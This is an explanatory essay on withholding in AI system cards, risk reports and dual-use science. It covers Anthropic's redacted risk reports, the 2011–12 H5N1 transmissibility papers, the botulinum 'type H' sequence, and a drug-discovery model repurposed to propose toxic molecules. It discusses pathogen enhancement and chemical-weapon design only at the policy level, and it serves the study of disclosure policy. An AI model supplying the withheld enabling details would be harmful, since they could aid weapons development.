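# What redacted AI system cards and dual-use papers withheld, and whether it mattered

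## What gets withheld, why, and how to tell whether it mattered

Scientists and technology companies sometimes publish a result but withhold part of the work behind it. A microbiologist may report a new toxin without its genetic sequence, and an AI company may report how its model scored on a test of weapons knowledge without publishing the questions. Codebreakers and weapons physicists have long done this. In the life sciences, it became a public dispute in 2011, when a US government advisory board asked two research teams to leave the methods out of their bird flu papers. In AI, the dispute began in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, initially withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. AI companies now publish long safety documents with passages blacked out, and readers have to decide how much to trust the rest.

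### What the documents are for

The methods section of a scientific paper describes the experiment in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it. Few readers ever repeat it, but most use the section to judge whether the experiment could support the paper's conclusions. They check how many animals the researchers used, what they compared the animals with, and what they counted as an infection.

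For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is the system card, which some developers call a model card. The developer publishes it with the model to report the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, an early example from March 2023, describes the model's unreliable and dangerous behaviour, then summarises what the company did about it before release. System cards have no fixed format. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, complain that companies often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may have used different versions, tools or settings.

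*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives readers a checklist for chemical and biological tests, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. The checklist includes the number of questions and the scoring method, the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, human scores for comparison, and the result that would have overturned the company's conclusion. The safeguards matter because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test. Its low score then measures the refusal, and is little evidence of what the model could tell a user who found a way around it.

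A risk report is a developer's argued assessment of how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. The report covers Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks it acceptable to carry on. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "risk report" rather than "safety case" because it estimates how large the risk is, without claiming to have met a level fixed in advance. Because readers of a risk report have to follow an argument, withholding one premise can hurt their understanding more than withholding a page of test scores.

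### Four ways of holding something back

Marked redactions are the easiest form to recognise because the public text shows the gap. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes the entry "7.7 [Appendix redacted]". That entry and the next are both listed at page 100. Readers can tell that an appendix exists, but not its subject or length.

A silent omission leaves no such trace. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers' reports frequently lack basic details of method, and a reader usually cannot tell whether the developer left them out for safety, for space or by oversight. In the extreme case, a company runs a test and never mentions it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, has an entry for these "file-drawer" risks, so called because unwelcome results tend to be filed away unpublished. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler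 and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps, starting with weaker versions, while watching for misuse. It mainly withholds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the idea of staged release to computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer before telling the public.

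Finally, a developer can publish nothing at all. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. This has become more important as companies use their strongest models in-house. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research, with limited outside oversight.

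METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it was made. METR thought this was valuable because it gave the public some assurance that the cuts did not affect other parts of the text. If cuts are unmarked, only someone who has seen the original can give that assurance.

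### Two reasons that are hard to tell apart

Developers usually say they withhold material either because it could help someone do harm or because it is commercially valuable. Anthropic's policy also allows redactions to meet legal obligations and protect personal privacy, but those reasons explain less of what is missing from a typical safety document.

Companies often give both reasons at once, so readers have to guess which one applies to a particular redaction. In a notice about its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed some text either because the text would "directly increase misuse-related risk" or because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify that. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that in many cases the justification will "necessarily be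 very high-level".

Some facts also fit both descriptions. Someone who wants to undo a company's filtering of dangerous material from its training data would like to know how the filtering works, and so would a rival building its own filter. The passages missing from the report that METR reviewed included details of data filtering, of how Anthropic trains its models, and of how successive models differ. METR had read these passages and agreed that they fell under the two stated reasons, but its own explanation was mostly about the advantage that competitors would gain.

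Readers have more reason to be patient with a redaction made for public safety than with one made to protect a trade secret. The safety redaction is partly for their own protection. When a company withholds a trade secret, readers lose some ability to check the work and the company benefits, so they can reasonably ask for more in return.

### The case for withholding

The standard argument starts from *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, if a well-prepared person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an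 especially potent possibility among many that are already public.

Redaction reduces some of these hazards more than others. Cutting a sequence from a paper removes the data but leaves the idea, since a competent reader can learn from the title alone that the thing can be done. Bostrom observes that merely showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that somebody else will succeed. The cut may even add to the attention hazard. An adversary must search among a vast number of ways to do harm, and someone who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden item is worth having. By this reasoning, a silent omission protects better than a marked one, though it also serves honest readers worst.

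Bostrom catalogues the harms information can cause but leaves others to weigh them, and he does not conclude that secrecy is generally wise. He says that in many cases the best response is to proceed as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance has dangers too. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which is a concern when a company decides on its own redactions.

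### The case against, and who gains from disclosure

Critics' first argument against withholding is that it hinders replication. McCaslin and colleagues argue that scientific claims become credible when other people can scrutinise, repeat and build on them. They cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. The argument is weaker for system cards than for laboratory science. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed card may not allow replication, because the tests may have used private versions of the model. The detail still lets readers judge whether a test was any good.

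The other argument is that governments and researchers have time to prepare safeguards and countermeasures if they know what a model can do. They can also avoid panicking over a model that can do very little.

How much defenders gain from publication varies from field to field, and Shevlane and Dafoe set out what it depends on. For attackers, they ask whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, a range the two call the Goldilocks zone. A published insight is most useful to a strong team that had narrowly missed it, code to a weaker team, and trained weights to anyone who cannot afford to train a model. For defenders, they ask whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute.

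For software flaws, the answers mostly favour publication once the manufacturer has had time to act. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

AI misuse often exploits human behaviour, which is harder to defend than software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's ability to recognise one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects fake voices might be impractical even if it exists, since using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more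 harm than good to security in "a significant fraction" of cases, and more often than in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe reached that conclusion by counting only effects on security, leaving out the general benefits of open science. They wrote in 2020, with fake text and fake voices in mind. When an AI model finds a flaw in ordinary software, the flaw can be patched, so the older reasoning largely applies again. Their argument against publishing is strongest for a virus with no vaccine.

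As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues propose leaving the sensitive details out of the public text, giving them to an independent third party, and printing that party's statement in the report. METR has played this part, and so could a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before their release. The arrangement works only if the third party can speak freely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies and gave all 12 zero on whether they committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. By July 2026, however, Anthropic's policy let reviewers of its risk reports publish anything except confidential information.

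### Five questions, and one that is harder

A reader can put the same five questions to any case of withholding.

1. What did the authors or the company hold back? A genetic sequence, a set of weights and a paragraph of a risk argument are useful to different people, so it matters which of them is missing.
2. From whom? Anthropic's policy promises the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees. Charnock and colleagues likewise distinguish public system cards from the private reports that some new rules require.
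3. For how long? Some authors name a date or a condition for release, such as a finished patch. Many name neither.
4. How did it come out, if it did? The authors may publish it later or someone may leak it. There is also reconstruction, in which outsiders arrive independently at the same thing or at something that does the same job.
5. What could outsiders not check in the meantime? A redaction is material if its content bears on whether the document's conclusion is right. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". In the 2025 report, METR judged only a few cuts material, among them an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Claude Opus 4.

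None of the answers establishes whether the withholding prevented any harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a 2003 case that shows the difficulty. A researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. There was no cheap remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Suppose the researcher had left the procedure out, and ten years later the police had no record of a burglary that used it. The omission would look like a success even if burglars had simply preferred crowbars. It might look like one even if they had used the procedure for years, since a thief with a master key leaves no broken door. Meanwhile, landlords would have kept trusting locks that they might otherwise have replaced, and the police record would not show that harm either.

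The same caution applies to harm that follows publication, because the thief may never have read the paper.

Reconstruction gives firmer evidence. If an unconnected group produces the same thing and publishes it eight months later, withholding kept it from the public for eight months at most. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the chance that another group soon will, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice beforehand, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by saying that another group soon would. But anyone judging afterwards whether the withholding mattered has to take the other group's publication into account.

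## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 strain of bird flu first infected people in 1997, in China, and killed six of the 18 who caught it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry, since it rarely passes between humans. Virologists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Health officials wanted to find out, because the answer affected how much they should spend on preparing for a pandemic.

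The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to investigate, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. By 2011 each group had made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people in flu transmission studies. Fouchier's virus worried people more because it was a modified H5N1, while Kawaoka's was a hybrid built mostly from the relatively mild flu that caused the 2009 pandemic.

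Fouchier announced the result in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta. The conference newspaper quoted him as calling it "very bad news, indeed" and saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, as Cohen recounts in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012). In November he told the journal Science that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By then both groups had submitted papers, Fouchier's to Science and Kawaoka's to Nature.

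### The board asks for redactions

The US government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee that advises it on research open to misuse. On 12 October 2011, eight members began to receive the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The rest of the board soon joined the review. On 21 November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. NIH made the recommendation public on 20 December. The board, which first met in 2005, had never before recommended such a restriction.

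The board could only advise, and the government had no authority over either journal. In the text that Science received, which Zimmer reproduced in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, the board asked for the removal of "experimental details and mutation data". The experimental details described how the groups had worked, and the mutation data listed the genetic changes in the finished viruses, which a skilled laboratory might use without repeating the experiments. But laboratories that monitor flu in birds wanted the mutation data too, so the board had no way to remove the dangerous information without also removing useful information.

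The members, who had been unanimous, explained their reasoning in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in a statement that the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They found the risk to the public to be "of unusually high magnitude", and feared that some person, organisation or government would use the details to develop similar viruses. They also thought that most of the benefit would survive redaction, because governments could start preparing once they knew that H5N1 could spread between mammals, which nobody had known before these experiments.

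Some members came to this view reluctantly. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told Nature that he had seen redaction as a slippery slope until the data and expert analysis persuaded him that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, supported the research but stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication.

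Both groups criticised the request and both agreed to it. The journals agreed too, provided that the government found a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them. Bruce Alberts, then editor-in-chief of Science, had assumed that a system for this already existed and was surprised to learn that it did not, CIDRAP News' *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012) reported. (Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, which covered the affair more closely than most outlets.)

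On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. The board later counted 36 signatories. The signatories stopped experiments that would make dangerous bird flu more transmissible between mammals, and all work with viruses that were already more transmissible. The board had discussed a different pause, on communicating such results widely. The moratorium lasted until January 2013, months after both papers were published.

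### What people believed about the virus

Until late February 2012, few people outside the two groups and the board could read the papers. The New York Times called Fouchier's creation a "doomsday virus". On 18 February ABC News wrongly reported that airborne transmission had killed all 40 of the ferrets in neighbouring cages. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both experiments, said most participants at a WHO meeting of specialists that month had also mistakenly thought that every ferret infected through the air died.

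On 29 February, Fouchier showed some of the data at a public meeting in Washington, and Cohen reported the figures. When the group put the virus into the noses of eight ferrets, one became severely ill and none died. The virus did kill ferrets that received very high doses directly into the lungs, but Fouchier had seen no severe disease in any animal that caught it from another. It also spread less well than seasonal flu, reaching three of four neighbouring ferrets in one test. Fouchier had reportedly claimed the opposite in Malta, and did not respond when Science asked about the discrepancy.

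Secrecy was only part of the cause of the alarm. Fouchier's own early descriptions had set it off, and journalists had exaggerated them. But because the papers were unavailable, an outside virologist who doubted the reports had nothing to check them against. Kawaoka did not say publicly that his virus had killed no ferrets until 25 January, more than a month after the board's request became public (CIDRAP News, *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal*, 2012). The WHO meeting helped little, since its participants had signed a confidentiality agreement. Fauci could announce that the meeting had clarified the facts, but could not say what had happened there. Cohen found it hard to establish which data were new. Fauci told Science that the point had mostly been to make sure people understood the old data.

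The correction also gave little reason to think that the new virus was milder than natural H5N1, because a ferret surviving an airborne infection is weak evidence that a person would. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) noted that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets only when researchers inoculated them directly, and that the same was true of natural H5N1. Yet natural H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, made this objection, and Science found seven members who said that the clarifications had not, at first sight, changed their minds.

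Fouchier also argued that past infections with seasonal flu would probably protect people from severe disease. He based this on an experiment in which ferrets previously infected with seasonal flu did not become severely ill with H5N1. Osterholm replied that no data beyond the animal model supported this claim, and that much evidence from human cases contradicted it.

### Why the redaction plan failed

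The board's plan depended on giving the removed details to people who could use them for public health. On 20 December the government said it was working on a secure way to do this. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, who would judge applications, and how to stop recipients from passing the material on, across many countries with different laws.

WHO brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Under tight security, they read both the complete and the redacted manuscripts, then concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health laboratories needed the information urgently. They preferred full publication after a campaign to explain the work to the public and a review of the safety questions. They also wanted the moratorium to continue.

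Some of them argued that redaction would fail even with a working system for sharing, because the groups had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. This is a good argument about experts, but redaction might still have stopped the less skilled readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. The Congressional Research Service thought that making the virus would take additional knowledge and skill even with the published methods. If so, redaction would have made the methods harder to obtain, but readers would have needed that additional knowledge and skill either way.

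The board also started late, as Fouchier had presented the results in Malta weeks before any member saw a manuscript. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that scientists routinely share early findings at conferences, and if a government later decides to restrict them, it may be unable to stop them spreading.

Export law then created a problem that the board had not expected. Many countries control the export of equipment and information that could help make weapons. The United States exempts basic research, but only while the researchers share it freely. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the two groups lost this exemption by agreeing to limit access. The board had designed the redaction so that health officials abroad could still see the details, but sending them those details was now illegal without a licence. When the board met again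 in March, the organisers needed special licences from both the US and Dutch governments before international experts could read the revised papers. The experts read them on paper and handed the copies back.

Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system quickly. Under such a law, a foreign health agency that received the details might have had to give them to anyone who asked.

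Redaction also created a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states agreed that countries would share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to keep the results from them. They could have responded by withholding samples, which would have left researchers everywhere knowing less about how the virus was changing.

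### The second vote

The board met again at NIH on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Collins and the health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a timeline from the National Academies. The details stayed out of print after the December announcement for a little over four months for Kawaoka's paper and a little over six for Fouchier's.

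NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's three main reasons. First, the revised papers did not appear to enable near-term misuse of the research, because the viruses described did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Second, the data could help with monitoring the virus and preparing for a pandemic. Third, other countries might cooperate less if the United States seemed to be withholding health information.

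The lack of any way to share the details selectively clearly weighed on the members too, though it is not among these reasons. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had ruled out a system for giving the details to some people and not others. That left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board later wrote only that officials had not yet found a mechanism and were still exploring the possibility. Either way, no such system was available when the members voted. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several others still thought controlled access would have been best. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the board had been wrong in November, because in March the members had different papers in front of them and had lost the option they preferred.

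The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They read the revised manuscript as describing viruses that spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original H5N1. Relman and Osterholm both voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. Osterholm also attacked the proceedings in a six-page letter that soon leaked.

According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), Osterholm accused NIH officials of planning a one-sided meeting to get the government out of an awkward position. He said the experts who told the board how hard it would be to repeat the work did the same kind of research and would be affected by the board's decision. Nobody from front-line disease control, he added, had tested the claim that the data would help them. He called the classified security briefing one of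 the most useless he had ever heard, partly because it did not cover the risk of careless scientists repeating the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom Osterholm had written, rejected the charges in a letter dated 25 April. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that the staff had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him. Officials from WHO and the US agriculture department had attended to speak about surveillance, and many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough. Her answer on the shortage of disinterested experts was weaker. She said that the board's own members filled that role, but NIH had funded the research and ran the board, and many members held NIH grants. Imperiale admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending a funder,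 but said that he had voted by conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Outsiders still cannot judge the dispute over the briefing because it remains classified.

"Published in full" also needs a qualification, because Osterholm's letter revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in the manuscript. The board had advised that the paper should contain no additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly dangerous and airborne. The version in Science therefore included everything the board had first wanted to remove, but not all of the laboratory's findings.

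### Whether defenders needed the details

Supporters of publication mostly argued that it would improve surveillance. Laboratories already collected flu viruses from birds and people. If they knew which genetic changes had allowed H5N1 to spread between ferrets, they could look for those changes in their samples. Officials could then choose better strains for vaccines and decide when to enlarge their stockpiles. Researchers had already found each of the changes in Fouchier's virus separately in nature, so all of them might one day appear in a single strain.

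The dissenters doubted that much of this would happen soon. They argued that wild viruses might become transmissible through other genetic changes, which laboratories could miss if they concentrated on one list. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Experts at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told Osterholm that without major new resources, the data would not fundamentally change what affected countries did. Kawaoka also thought it was more important to look for the traits that genetic changes produce than for particular changes.

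There was even less evidence that full publication would help develop vaccines. Osterholm complained that the March meeting had heard no data on using the mutations to develop vaccines or antiviral drugs. Kawaoka's group had shown that existing vaccines and antivirals worked against its hybrid. That was valuable to know, but a redacted paper could have reported it, along with the central finding that H5N1 could spread between mammals. Full publication added the list of mutations and the means of repeating the work. The majority's claim about surveillance depends on those additions, and in March 2012 it was mainly a forecast.

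Nature had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future. Science's editors instead supported an international system for sharing details with people who needed them. The board also urged the government to build such a system quickly, because it expected more papers like Fouchier's. Researchers have since taken up this idea, called managed access, for protein design data.

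### The 1918 flu papers

The board had faced a similar choice once before. In September 2005, it reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed millions of people. It recommended publishing both in full, and the virus's genome became public.

On the evidence about harm alone, the 1918 virus looks like the stronger case for secrecy. It was known to have spread between people and killed them, while for the H5N1 viruses in the papers this had to be inferred from ferrets. One possible reason for treating H5N1 more strictly is that relatives of the 1918 virus have circulated among humans for most of the time since, so many people probably have some immunity to it. In January 2012 the board stressed how deadly epidemics had been when people had no immunity to a disease. H5N1 also killed a far higher proportion of patients, at least among confirmed cases.

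Keim told Nature that he wished the board had taken longer over the 1918 papers, and that he had some regrets about the decision because a different one would have affected policy. In 2007 the board recommended that researchers and institutions identify risky projects early and that the government develop ways to communicate sensitive results, including restricted publication. Little came of this, because scientists resisted the extra procedures. Four years later the board had to improvise, after both experiments were finished and the papers were already at the journals.

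### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*, because the American journal would have a constitutional right to publish it as soon as it arrived. European Union rules from 2009 require a licence to export certain materials that could be used in weapons, including highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and technical data about them. The American debate had taken Dutch ministers by surprise, and an export licence seemed to them the only tool available, according to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*.

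Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, and he applied for a licence only under protest. Publishing without one could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. The government held a meeting on the matter on 23 April 2012 and granted the licence on 27 April, four weeks after the American board's vote.

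Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish that scientists did not need permission to publish. It argued that Fouchier had been doing basic research and that his methods were already well known. On 20 September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government. The judges held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). They also said scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work qualified for the basic-research exemption.

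In 2015 the Amsterdam court of appeal annulled that ruling. Van der Bruggen dates the decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July. The judges held that Erasmus had no case to bring, since it had received the export licence, and they did not settle whether a scientific paper can need one. The government kept its position. In a reply to parliament in the 2015–16 session, published in the Officiële bekendmakingen (the Dutch official publications), it said researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence.

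The licence requirement covers only organisms on a European list. In 2013 another bird flu, H7N9, emerged in China and infected 135 people, of whom 43 died. Fouchier was among the scientists planning experiments that might make it more transmissible. He noted that H7N9 was not on the list, and did not expect the ruling to affect that work.

### US policy on such research since 2012

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government told its agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of risky experiment with listed pathogens and toxins. NIH found 785 projects that used these pathogens or toxins and classed ten, including seven on flu, as dual-use research of concern. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the White House suspended new grants for gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new properties)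 on flu, SARS and MERS, as van der Bruggen recounts. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals likely to produce more dangerous pandemic pathogens. A broader policy, issued in May 2024, took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and given the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Some virologists think restrictions have already gone too far. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 paper prompted by the spread of H5N1 in cattle, argues that cautious enforcement and public hostility since the covid pandemic deter scientists from studying the viruses that could readily evolve from those now circulating.

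## Withheld sequences and molecules: botulinum toxin, toxic compounds and designed proteins

In October 2013, the Journal of Infectious Diseases published the discovery of a new botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and let the California researchers who found it withhold its gene sequence because it might help someone exploit the finding. The US biosecurity board had first asked Science and Nature to publish dangerous findings in this way. Later, a drug company withheld a list of poisonous molecules that its AI model had proposed, and a team led by Microsoft gave its most sensitive protein designs to an outside organisation that decides who may see them.

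### The botulinum toxin called type H

Botulinum toxins paralyse people by blocking the chemical signals that nerves send. By 2013 scientists recognised seven types, A to G, the last of which was found in 1970. They class two toxins as different types if the antitoxin for one does not stop the other. Reporting a new type therefore meant reporting that the existing antitoxins did not work against it.

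Barash and Arnon (2013), in *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum*, reported an eighth type of botulinum toxin. They worked at the California Department of Public Health and had found the bacterium in a case of infant botulism, which the patient survived. It produced the familiar type B toxin and a second toxin, which they called type H, that resisted the antitoxins they tried.

The sequence was sensitive because a laboratory could use it to make the toxin without having the bacterium. David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's bird flu data, argued in an accompanying editorial that both the strain and the sequence would "pose serious risks to public health" until an effective antitoxin was in use, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *There's a New Breed of Botulism*. The California researchers consulted several federal agencies before deciding to withhold the sequence,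 and the journal waived its rule that authors must put sequences in a public database, CIDRAP reported. But Korch (2014) wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that government officials had not recommended withholding the sequence or put any conditions on publication.

The journal planned to release the sequence once an antitoxin for type H existed. Ron Fouchier, who had waited months to publish his own paper the year before, thought the California researchers could have held everything back until then. "Why rush now?" he asked Branswell, a health reporter writing for Scientific American. David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, replied that the news was important enough to share with other scientists. If the toxin was untreatable, Hooper had the better argument, because health agencies need to know about a toxin to prepare for it.

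But nobody outside the department could test whether the toxin was untreatable, because the department withheld the bacterium as well as the sequence. *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), a letter to the journal by Eric Johnson, a botulism specialist at the University of Wisconsin, disputed that the toxin was a new type. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which would have to deal with an outbreak, waited two years for the strain, according to KRCU's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). That story ran 14 months after the Californian paper, so part of the wait must have come before publication.

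Once the strain arrived, scientists from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin in mice and in nerve cells grown in the laboratory. The antitoxin in the US emergency stockpile worked in both. The toxin was a natural hybrid of types A and F, and the part the immune system recognises was very similar to type A. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory team, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker, though she called this a guess.

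Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the Californian paper. They already knew from the CDC's preliminary tests that an antitoxin worked, although the CDC's full results did not appear until June 2015.

The journal had made release of the sequence depend on an antitoxin that already existed. Proving that the antitoxin worked required the toxin, which another laboratory could have obtained only from the bacterium or the sequence, and the department controlled both. Withholding the sequence had therefore delayed the research that would have led to its release.

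For 20 months, until the CDC's results appeared, published research described the toxin as untreatable, although the government had a treatment in storage. Paul Keim, who had been acting chair of the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, reviewed the case in a commentary published with the CDC's results. He praised the Californians for recognising the danger and thought the journal had been right to print the warning without the sequence. But he and others believed the department could have shared the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and could have given other research teams the sequence in confidence, under the contracts laboratories use to exchange materials. Instead, scientists had to determine the sequence again.

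Keim also wrote that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives". The department replied that its discoveries did not typically matter to national security and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed carefully. To prevent future abuse, Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that authors could commit to eventual release.

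The Californians had some reason for alarm. Existing antitoxins are much less efficient against this toxin than against the standard types, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review. Many researchers have nevertheless dropped the label H, because it implies that no existing antitoxin works. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016) named the toxin after the two types it combines.

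### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, uses an AI model called MegaSyn to propose molecules that might become medicines. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organised a conference on how such technology could be misused. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's scientists began with a thought experiment and then ran it on a computer, using the model to generate poisons. In six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules, many of them predicted to be more toxic than one of the deadliest known nerve agents.

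The paper includes a chart of the predicted toxicities. Urbina and colleagues withheld the molecules and the model.

The experiment was close to the company's normal work. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London who co-wrote the paper, hoped that it would be "a useful springboard for policy development". The redaction did little to hinder that purpose, because a regulator can understand that a drug-discovery model might be used to design weapons without seeing the molecules.

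A chemist who wanted to know how serious the danger was had much less to go on. The toxicities were software predictions, and Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents* points out that they might be wrong. Because the model was withheld, outsiders could not measure its accuracy on compounds of known toxicity. They also lacked the molecules, so they could not judge how many were stable, how many a laboratory could make, or how many were minor variations on known agents. Such variations may have been common, since a follow-up, *AI in drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2023), describes the output as the nerve agent and tens of thousands of its analogs, or chemical relatives.

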